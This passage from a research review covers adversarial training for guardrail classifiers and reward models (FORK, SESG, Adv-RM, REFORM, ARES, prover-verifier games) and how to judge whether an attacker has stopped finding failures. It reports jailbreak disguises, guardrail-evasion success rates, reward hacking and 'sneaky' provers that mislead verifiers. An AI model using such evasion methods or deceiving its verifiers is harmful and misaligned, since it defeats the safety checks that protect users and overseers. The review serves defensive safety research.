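| Ten rounds, growing store | 8.22% | 7.48% | 2.99% | 12.52% |

Under the normal rule, the frozen store accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in missed attacks. The growing store reduced misses by a further 2.6 points but blocked slightly more harmless tasks. On unfamiliar scenarios, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

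Under the strict rule, the growing store has no advantage, and even the untrained guard misses only 3.18% of attacks. The untrained guard had already flagged most of the violations but asked for verification instead of blocking them. Much of what the guard learned in ten rounds was therefore to block actions it already found suspicious. That is useful if nobody acts on the weaker warnings, but it isn't the same as learning to recognize new kinds of attack.

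### Progress from round to round

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on individual rounds. Its guardrail is a general language model that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions, so it resembles an LLM judge more than a trained classifier. The attacker and the guardrail keep the same weights throughout, but each has a library of written advice that another model revises after every round. The attacker also reads the guardrail's explanations for rejecting actions and uses them to plan its next attempt.

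Training used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless goal in the same setting. Man and colleagues saved every version of the attacker and the guardrail, and afterwards ran each attacker against each guardrail. The table gives the average success rate across attackers, with five attempts per harmful goal.

| Guardrail | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 96.9% |
| Starting instructions, no learned advice | 51.0% |
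| After one update | 36.5% |
| After two updates | 32.7% |
| After three or four updates | between 32.7% and 37.5% |

The starting instructions did more than all the learned advice, and learning stopped helping after two updates. At that point, attacks still succeeded on about a third of the harmful goals, so the attackers hadn't run out of attacks. Each new attacker also beat the previous one by 1.6 to 4.7 points against the current guardrail. With only 65 pairs, each pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so the small movements in later rounds could easily be noise. The figures also come from a single run on the training tasks, so they show how learning progressed but don't measure how safe the guardrail would be elsewhere.

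The saved attackers turned out to have different strengths. The third was the strongest against the first three guardrails but not against the last two, where the second and the fourth did best. A guardrail that trains only against the latest attacker could therefore become vulnerable again to an earlier one. To prevent this, Man and colleagues choose opponents with the maximin rule

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x \min_y\; x^\top M y$$

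where $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker $i$ against guardrail $j$, and $x$ and $y$ are mixtures of attackers and guardrails. The rule selects the mixture of attackers that does best against the mixture of guardrails that resists it most. Suppose attacker A succeeds 40% of the time against guardrail 1 and 10% against guardrail 2, while attacker B does the reverse. The rule gives A and B equal weight, so the next guardrail has to resist both. On a separate set of tasks, the attack success rate was 31.1% with this rule and 36.2% when training used only the latest opponents.

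Qi and colleagues also ran saved attackers against saved guardrails. Later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better, but an attacker with 150 strategies fooled the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of requests. Attacks from families not used in training got past the final guardrail 26% of the time, down from 54% at the 50-strategy stage.

### Six rounds in production

Ming and colleagues report on a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that went through six rounds of training while screening Sangfor's customer traffic. The system, SESG, has no attacker model searching for failures. Reports of new threats come from customers, Sangfor's security staff, published research, and a program that looks for clusters of traffic unlike the training data. Staff confirm each threat before a round begins, partly to make it harder for outsiders to steer the training by sending misleading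 traffic.

Language models then expand 30 or more examples of the threat into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, a model extracts rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests whose labels are already known. For a new harmful topic, the models also write harmless requests on the same topic, such as requests for material that discourages gambling, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block every request about it.

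The retrained guardrail goes into production if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the models generate new data. In the remaining cases, the guardrail goes through reinforcement learning, which is meant to repair it. Two of the six rounds needed this step.

| Round | New threat | F1 before the round | F1 after the round | F1 after round six |
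|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Later rounds hardly affected what the guardrail had learned earlier, which supports retraining on all the old data. Results on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or improved slightly. The guardrail also did well on published attacks similar to the three disguises, with F1 scores from 92.4 to 97.1, although its training data included none of these attacks.

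But training the guardrail on one threat did little to help it detect others. Its F1 on disguised mathematics rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 over the five rounds devoted to other threats, then jumped to 97.0 in the round that trained on it. Its F1 on misinformation about sovereignty barely changed until the guardrail trained on examples of it.

Speed therefore matters a lot in this approach. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handled poorly. Sangfor's staff took over that case after two failed attempts.

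## Retraining reward models on the failures found

Unlike a classifier, which can learn from a single misclassified text, a reward model learns only from comparisons. Developers therefore have to pair each failure with a response that should have scored higher.

### From an attack to a preference pair

In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues build these pairs automatically. The attack is the rejected response, and the preferred one is an ordinary response to the same prompt, written by the language model that the attacker started from. To keep out weak answers, they choose an ordinary response that the target scores above its average for that prompt. The attack scores higher still, so the target ranks every new pair in the wrong order. They add the pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined set.

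Suppose the target gave the attack a score of 5 and the ordinary response a score of 1. Its probability for the correct choice would be $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$, for a loss of about 4.0, compared with 0.05 for a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3. The new reward model doesn't start with those scores, but if the ordinary data lead it towards the same mistake, this pair will produce a large gradient against it.

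The method assumes that the attack is worse than the ordinary response. This is easier to satisfy than a classifier's label, which requires the attack to be bad in absolute terms. Still, for about a fifth of the attacks on one of the leading reward models, human raters didn't confirm that the attack was worse. In some of those cases they may have rated the two responses equally good, but in others a reward model trained on the pair would learn to penalize the better answer.

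### What retraining achieved in Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues retrained only their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three leading ones they had attacked. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. A third round would have done little to improve the chatbots trained against the reward model. Retraining on about 1,000 pairs gave the best results, and using more made the chatbot worse.

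In the simulated setting, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model reached its highest gold reward after about 50 steps and then declined. Adversarially training the reward model raised the peak only slightly, but the gold reward fell much less afterwards.

With real human comparisons, the ordinary policy peaked at about 80 steps. Policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as ordinary policies did. That is useful even if the peak hardly moves, because developers usually have no gold reward for judging when to stop.

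The evidence for the longer runs comes from two LLM judges and a reward model, which graded responses to 128 prompts. No people graded the responses. One of the judges, Llama 405B, had missed most of the failures that people saw in one of the Nemotron reward models, so it could also miss some of the decline in a chatbot.

### Why the benchmark score hardly moved

The repaired reward model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for an ordinary one. It gained most on difficult chat comparisons (from 61.2 to 64.0) and lost a little on easy ones (from 97.2 to 96.1).

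A benchmark like this tests whether a reward model can rank a fixed set of responses, few of which look like an attack. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one ordinary response in 10,000. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs contains 6,000 responses, so it would probably include at most one of these, and fixing the flaw would change the score by a few hundredths of a point at most. A policy that writes 60,000 responses during training would produce about six overrated ones, even if training didn't make them more common.

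Adv-RM succeeded against the three leading reward models despite their high scores on RewardBench. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version from each training run to keep, and this may have narrowed the gap between the repaired model and the ordinary one.

### Retraining on REFORM's variants

Pathmanathan and Huang retrain the reward model on the failures that REFORM finds by using the reward model's score to steer a language model's word choices. They start from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margin. Earlier work had suggested that such pairs have an outsized influence on what a reward model learns. A variant of a response must also change the score a lot to reverse one of these rankings, so each reversal is a large error by the reward model.

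Each selected pair can produce two new ones. In the first, a good variant that scored too low is preferred to the original bad response. In the second, the original good response is preferred to a bad variant that scored too high.

| Dataset | Original pairs | With REFORM's pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
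| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Accuracy here is the share of unaltered test pairs that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model ranks correctly. With 512 test pairs per dataset, both drops are within the sampling error of about 2 points.

The training sets grew by 10%, or two new pairs for every selected one, which is the most the method can add. This is a little odd, because REFORM doesn't fool the reward model every time. Either Pathmanathan and Huang kept trying until each attack worked, or the reward model already ranked some of the added pairs correctly.

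Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by having another model alter the good responses in four ways, then measuring how much the reward model's accuracy fell. The alterations were padding the responses, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The retrained models lost less accuracy on average, though not when harmful words were capitalized, and Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35% to 45%. However, the test may favor REFORM because the failures it found are also padded, oddly capitalized or misspelled in the published examples, so the altered responses resemble the new training data.

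Retraining from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the finished BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

REFORM also differs from Adv-RM in how it trains the reward model to treat garbled text. Many of REFORM's good variants are garbled refusals, so training on them teaches the reward model to reward a refusal even when it is garbled, whereas Adv-RM's pairs teach it to score gibberish lower. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that readability should come from the policy's starting model, and that training won't produce garbled text if the starting model doesn't. Chatbots trained against REFORM's reward model did stay readable, and their replies were slightly less harmful.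 But the argument depends on the policy staying close to its starting point, and long optimization against a reward model tends to move it away.

### Repairing the reward model before the chatbot

A reward model's error does the most damage when the chatbot already makes the same mistake, because training then reinforces it. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) search for such cases in conversations about harmful requests. Their attacker is an 8-billion-parameter language model with its safety training removed. It builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful and one safe response to it.

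The chatbot under test answers the prompt, and an LLM judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The reward model also scores the responses. This gives three kinds of failure:

| What happens | What the failure is used to repair |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is safe, but the reward model overrates the attacker's harmful response | Reward model |
| The chatbot gives a harmful answer, and the reward model scores it low | Chatbot |
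| The chatbot gives a harmful answer, and the reward model scores it high | Both |

After 500 rounds of random combinations, the attacker begins to favor ingredients that have worked. If an ingredient has weight $w$, a success changes it to

$$w' = \min\Big(w\Big(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\Big(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\Big)\Big),\ 0.15\Big)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's rating and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. A very harmful answer that the reward model scores at 0 raises the weight by 20%, and one that it scores at 40 or more raises it by 40%. The cap of 0.15 stops one ingredient from taking over. The weight of the broader category also rises, so the attacker tries related ingredients too.

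Liang and colleagues collected 4,000 failures from a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters and a Skywork reward model with 4 billion. They first fine-tuned the reward model on its own failures, mixed with general preference data and examples that discourage needless refusals. They then trained the chatbot using the updated reward model. If they had trained the chatbot first, it would have learned from a reward model that still gave high scores to some harmful answers.

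The next table compares ARES with the chatbot before safety training and with the same two-stage repair using 10,800 general-purpose safety pairs.

| Measure | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe replies, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
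| General knowledge, MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |

The same type of LLM judge that found the failures also graded the replies for safety. In a check of 100 replies, three security researchers agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much repairing the reward model helped. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on 3,000 ARES prompts without repairing the reward model, and 86% of its replies on HarmBench were safe. When they repaired both the reward model and the chatbot, 91% were safe with only 2,000 examples. The runs also differed in other ways, so the reward model's repair may not account for the whole difference.

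The repaired reward model's overall RewardBench score rose only from 94.8 to 95.5, much as in Adv-RM. But its score on DoNotAnswer, a part of the benchmark made up of requests a chatbot should refuse, rose from 78.7 to 94.8. This part happened to test for the kind of failure the attacker had looked for, but the improvement barely showed in the overall average. The model's score for preferring an answer over a refusal on harmless requests fell slightly, from 95.2 to 93.4.

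When Liang and colleagues ran the attacker again on the repaired system, the share of attempts that exposed a failure had dropped from 63.5% to 4.3%.

### Games with answers known in advance

Wrong labels are much less of a problem if the correct answers are known before the attack starts. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses grade-school math problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. Its "verifier" is a reward model for correctness, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions with the usual comparison loss.

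The "prover" is a larger language model that plays two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. For each solution, let $V'$ be the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

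$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A persuasive wrong solution earns the sneaky prover a positive reward and the helpful prover a negative one. Each round, the verifier restarts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers, half right and half wrong. The provers then train against the new verifier.

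To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards, for up to 8,000 steps each. A verifier built with 1% of the prover's computing power resisted all three kinds of prover from the second round on. One built with 0.1% remained vulnerable to two of them until the fifth round. Even smaller verifiers made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they hadn't tuned the training for every size.

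People also had 45 seconds to check each solution. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which solved fewer problems. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but its solutions were much harder to check.

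The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds, though this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, repeating the game without an answer key would be a problem, because the wrong solutions that get past a better verifier would also be the ones human labelers are most likely to mislabel.

One failed version of the game suggests a problem for Adv-RM. When the reward put correctness ahead of persuasion, the two provers developed such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart. The verifier could then score well by recognizing which prover wrote a solution, without checking the math. In Adv-RM, every new rejected response comes from the attacker and every new preferred one from the ordinary model, so a reward model could also learn to recognize the source. This might be one reason why using more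 than 1,000 pairs did harm, although Bukharin and colleagues attribute it to the attacks' lack of variety. Kirchner and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing right and wrong solutions from each prover, but this requires knowing which solutions are right.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies a similar game to process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. The attacker takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to introduce an error. The attacker earns 1 if the step is now wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the reward model's training data is correct steps, and the rest is errors from current and earlier attackers, so that the reward model keeps detecting old errors.

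A program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its meaning, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference. This is less reliable than checking a final answer, because a valid but unusual step could fail the comparison. The attacker would then earn a point even though the reward model was right.

Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide other language models as they solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points on unfamiliar tasks. The average gain in their main results, which cover four language models and five benchmarks, is smaller, at about 2.3 points. There was no gain on the benchmark drawn from the same source as the training problems, and a gain of about 3 points on the other four. This pattern is consistent with the aim of adversarial training, which is to help with errors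 that the original data don't cover.

### Repairs that need no trained attacker

The simplest alternative is to average the scores of several reward models, so that one model's error counts for less. A more conservative version also subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. Suppose two reward models score a bad response 5 and −3. The average is 1, so a policy may still learn to write it. Subtracting the standard deviation, 4, lowers the score to −3.

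The penalty also affects ordinary responses, where disagreement is mostly noise. If two models score a good answer 2.0 and 1.0, and both score a slightly worse one 1.2, the averages of 1.5 and 1.2 rank the answers correctly. The penalty lowers the better answer's score to 1.0, which puts it below the worse one. Adv-RM avoids this by using disagreement only to find extreme cases before the final training.

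Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with both kinds of ensemble. Adv-RM matched or outperformed each in the simulated setting, and its training was the most stable with real human comparisons. Ensembles also run every member on every response throughout the policy's training, whereas Adv-RM does the computation for its attacker beforehand.

A stronger competitor, RRM, adds pairs in which one response belongs to a different prompt, which teaches the reward model that an answer has to fit the question. These pairs take almost no effort to label, because a random answer to another question is nearly always worse. Policies trained with RRM were still less stable than those trained with Adv-RM, but developers could use both methods. Pathmanathan and Huang found REFORM more robust than RRM, which in their setup used eight times the original number of pairs.

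Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, replace the attacker with simple edits. They swap characters or tokens in a response, or insert an unrelated sentence. They then add a penalty to the training loss whenever the edited version scores higher than the original. They need no human labels for this, because random damage rarely improves an answer. They combine this method with small shifts in the text's numerical representation, chosen to increase the loss.

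Training a reward model against one kind of edit often failed to protect it against the others. Combining the kinds of edit in training worked better, and chatbots trained with the resulting reward models did less reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired reward models against such standard attacks. Adv-RM's training against its own attacker may likewise fail to protect against other attacks.

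Developers can also leave the reward model as it is. During the chatbot's training, Beigi and colleagues use the Auditor they trained against their Hacker to lower the reward for any response that looks like an exploit. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. But the Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input, so a developer who later retrains the reward model would probably have to train a new Auditor too.

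## What it shows when an attacker stops finding failures

Bukharin and colleagues stopped retraining their reward model once Adv-RM's attack no longer worked. It's a natural place to stop, but an attacker can run out of failures for several reasons:

- The target has become robust, so any attacker would rarely find a failure.
- The attacker has become narrow. It repeats a few patterns that the target now catches and never tries the ones that would still work.
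- The target has learned the attacker's style. It reacts to how this attacker writes, without judging the content any better.

The success rate falls in all three cases. To tell them apart, a developer can test the target on attacks of a different kind and on harmless texts written in the attacker's style.

| Explanation | Attacks of a different kind | Harmless texts in the attacker's style |
|---|---|---|
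| Robust target | Mostly fail | Mostly pass |
| Narrow attacker | Succeed about as often as before | Mostly pass |
| Target learned the style | Succeed about as often as before | Often flagged |

Real results will usually be a mixture, since a target can become somewhat more robust while also learning to distrust a style.

### Attackers that narrow while they succeed

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a chatbot in turn with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. In the best run, the success rate of attacks on the chatbot fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference.

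An attacker that varies its wording doesn't necessarily vary its attacks. Of two methods tried for keeping word choices varied, one increased the variety of attacks slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

An attacker can also fail because it never learned to attack well. When both models started without prior training, the chatbot quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker's early failures were a bad sign, because the resulting chatbot was less safe. Its average attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.1%, compared with 4.9% when the attacker had trained first.

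GRPO makes this situation hard to escape. If every attack in a group fails, their rewards all equal the group average and the attacker learns nothing from them. If the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, about 1.6% of the groups will contain a success, which is one or two of the 96. The attacker then practically stops learning, even though the target still has failures to find.

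*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much less varied an attacker's attacks become. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small chatbot. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice on batches of the size just described. A classifier judged each attack, and the attacker earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The chatbot then trained to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given, while continuing to answer harmless prompts.

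To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests not used in training. An embedding model turned each attack into a vector, and $d_b$ is the average cosine distance between the attacks on request $b$. The share of variety that the attacker kept is

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

The success rates in the table are for a single attack per request against the original chatbot, so they don't depend on how much the chatbot improved.

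| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after 12 rounds (ADR) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row matters because the attacks got longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar vectors. Length explains some, but not most, of the narrowing. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or as a hypothetical also rose from 14% of successes at the start of training to 63% at the end, although an automatic method assigned the strategy labels and nobody checked them by hand.

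In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling. Run 1 still had an ADR of 1.08 after four rounds, so a developer who checked only then would have found nothing wrong.

Tava used four precautions to make training more stable: a loss that doesn't favor long attacks, a limit on the number of examples per update, a gradual start to each update, and a cap on how strongly an update rewards large changes in word probabilities. The attacks still became less varied, so these precautions weren't enough. Tava did no run without them, so we can't tell whether they helped. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

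The attacker's success rate rose throughout, even against the retrained chatbot, but the results show how an attacker could stop finding failures. By the end of Run 1, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes. A target that learned to block only that framing would at first stop about four fifths of the successful attacks, and could still be vulnerable to everything else.

The figures come from a chatbot and may not hold for classifiers. The cause probably does apply to classifiers, because an attacker rewarded only for fooling one has just as little reason to vary its method. ADR can also be used for classifiers, but developers should calculate it only from attacks that a labeler has confirmed, because an attacker could increase its variety by producing harmless text.

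### Comparing saved versions

Running every saved attacker against every saved target can show whether the attacker has weakened. Suppose the success rate falls from 40% in the first round to 8% in the second. If the second attacker succeeds only 15% of the time against the first target, most of the fall comes from a weaker attacker. If it instead succeeds 45% of the time, the attacker has improved and the fall comes from a stronger target.

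Man and colleagues' FORK guardrail partly passed this check, because its attackers kept getting slightly better while the guardrail's average results levelled off. Redwood Research describes a similar comparison in its original account of the injury classifier, where later classifiers caught most of the attacks written against earlier ones, but earlier classifiers missed most of the attacks written against later ones. Redwood took this as a sign that retraining fixed old failures without creating many new ones.

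However, all the attackers in such a comparison come from the same training loop and may share a style. Later classifiers had also trained on attacks like those aimed at earlier ones, so the comparison can't rule out that the target has learned to recognize that style.

### Holding out kinds of attack

Developers can test for this by keeping whole families of attack out of training. Qi and colleagues did so for DARWIN-Guard, grouping strategies by how they work instead of how they are worded. They tested it with 30 strategies from the held-out families, combined with 100 harmful requests, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 54% to 26%. It fell only to 38% when the attacker's store of strategies grew without feedback from the current guardrail, and to 49% when the store stayed at 50 strategies.

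This is fairly good evidence of real improvement, because a guardrail that had learned only the style of the training attacks should have improved little on the new families. But the held-out attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who can adapt and try again would do better than they did.

Robustness to one family of attacks can also give no protection against another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware classifiers against two attacks. One uses the classifier's gradients to make small numerical changes to the input, and the other searches through a tree of possible changes. Training against the tree search gave no protection against the gradient attack, and training against the gradient attack didn't consistently help against the tree search. Malware isn't text, but text classifiers could have the same problem.

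The test on harmless inputs should use the attacker's own disguises, because ordinary harmless text can't reveal whether the target model has learned to react to their style. DARWIN-Guard shows why this test is necessary, since it blocked far more harmless prompts when its training left out disguised harmless requests.

### Attackers from outside the loop

A stronger test uses an attacker that played no part in training and can adapt to the finished target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reached this conclusion for image classifiers. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with knowledge of how the defense works, and compares a final attack of this kind to evaluating a model on test data. If the developers then change the defense, they need a new attack.

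A failed adaptive attack doesn't show that a defense is robust if little effort went into the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defenses for language models. They attacked 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four of the defenses were guardrails that filter text. Existing attacks had succeeded against these 0% to 26% of the time, and the new attacks succeeded 71% to 94% of the time. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defenses can be broken but not how much computing power it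 takes.

Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on chatbots that two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had hardened by training them together with an attacker. The new attacker succeeded on 92% of requests against the LSA chatbot and 97% to 100% against three MAGIC chatbots, with up to 60 tries per request and averages between 3 and 21. They didn't report results for the same chatbots before hardening, so the earlier training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't make the chatbots robust.

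They also attacked two guardrails that other developers had trained on fixed datasets. One of them, Qwen3Guard, caught 98.2% of the HarmBench requests as written, but the attacker got 99.7% of its HarmBench requests past it by rewriting them, in 2.7 tries on average. A language model checked that each successful rewrite kept its harmful intent, and checking with a second model gave nearly the same rate.

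In FORK, Man and colleagues trained a guardrail in rounds against Claude Sonnet 5, then tested it on new tasks against GLM-5, another company's model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 running the guardrail's instructions, the average attack success rate was 14.1%, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail. Judging by a comparison with the untrained guardrail, most of this reduction came from something other than training in rounds.

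| Guardrail, run on Qwen3-32B | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Starting instructions, fixed rejection message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Starting instructions, explains its rejections | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| After training, explains its rejections | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The guardrail stopped as many attacks with its starting instructions and a fixed rejection message as it did after training, so the rounds of training weren't what made it hard to get past. Explaining rejections gave the attacker useful hints. Training was still useful because it removed most of that disadvantage and let agents complete more legitimate tasks. Man and colleagues also note that an attacker trained against the finished guardrail might find other failures.

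For reward models, there is less evidence from outside attackers. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers against their finished verifiers, but used much the same method as in the game. Liang and colleagues tested their repaired system with the same attacker that had found its failures, so their results on public safety benchmarks are better evidence that the system improved.

Training a chatbot against a repaired reward model also tests the repair independently, because the chatbot searches for high scores in its own way. After the repair, Bukharin and colleagues could train chatbots for longer before their responses got worse. This is better evidence about the reward model than the failure of Adv-RM's own attack.

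### How much a clean run proves

Even if an attacker finds nothing, the target may still fail occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all of $n$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean run of 2,598 attempts, the number of human questions in Perez and colleagues' comparison, would put the rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. To get the limit down to one in a million, a developer would need three million clean attempts.

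The limit applies only to inputs drawn the way the attacker drew them. Redwood estimated that its classifier, before any adversarial training, let an injury through in 0.003% of ordinary stories. A random sample of 2,598 such stories would contain no failures about 92% of the time, and the 0.12% limit would then be correct for ordinary stories. But a contractor using Redwood's rewriting tool needed only 13 minutes to find a failure in the same classifier.

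A narrow attacker's attempts also aren't independent. If the 2,598 attempts are rewordings of 20 ideas, and rewording never changes the outcome, they count as only 20 attempts. The limit is then about 14%.

The result is weaker still if the labeler misses real failures. If it recognizes only a share $\eta$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(n\eta)$. Llama 405B recognized about 30% for one of the Nemotron reward models. At that rate, 2,598 attempts without a confirmed failure would give a limit of about 0.4%.

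Developers who retrain until they get a clean run may also get one by chance. A target that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 attempts. If retraining doesn't change the failure rate and the developers repeat the test after each of ten rounds, they have about a 40% chance of at least one clean run. They should therefore run the final test once, on a version they have already chosen, with attacks they didn't use to choose it.

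### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood changed its mind about what its results showed. The original case for adversarial training was that an AI system might behave well almost all the time but still fail disastrously in rare situations, which developers could find and train on before release. Retraining the injury classifier seemed to support this, because contractors with the tool then took twice as long to find a failure, and the classifier's performance on ordinary stories didn't get worse.

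One reader had hoped for an approach that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and called a doubling disappointing. Ziegler agreed that there was a long way to go. He thought the project had made more progress on attack than on defense, and said that 4,900 examples from the rewriting tool weren't many for a model with 304 million parameters.

Redwood later added a note saying the announcement had been too positive given the "somewhat weak results". The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, but random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer. The sudden death in the garden, which also got past the classifier, had taken only about 40 minutes to write with the tool.

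The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag texts that showed signs of their attacks. Their measurements couldn't rule this out, because the contractors who tested the final classifier used the same methods that had produced its training data.

One of their follow-up results complicates this explanation. With the threshold at 0.5 instead of Redwood's very strict setting, the classifier passed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites made with the tool, though most such rewrites contained injuries. A classifier that had thoroughly learned the style would have flagged many of them. This one had probably learned only to score such texts slightly higher, which was enough to catch some at the strict threshold.

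The team's own choices could explain the weak results, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training fails. They retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. Retraining in many small rounds might have blocked those tactics early and forced the contractors to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories. Most of the contractors' attacks were also borderline, so the classifier was trained on few examples of blatant injuries.

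They still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches for AI systems whose rare failures could be catastrophic. But they expected the same difficulty with much more capable systems, which may learn to resist only the attacks used in training if those attacks are too weak to fool them.
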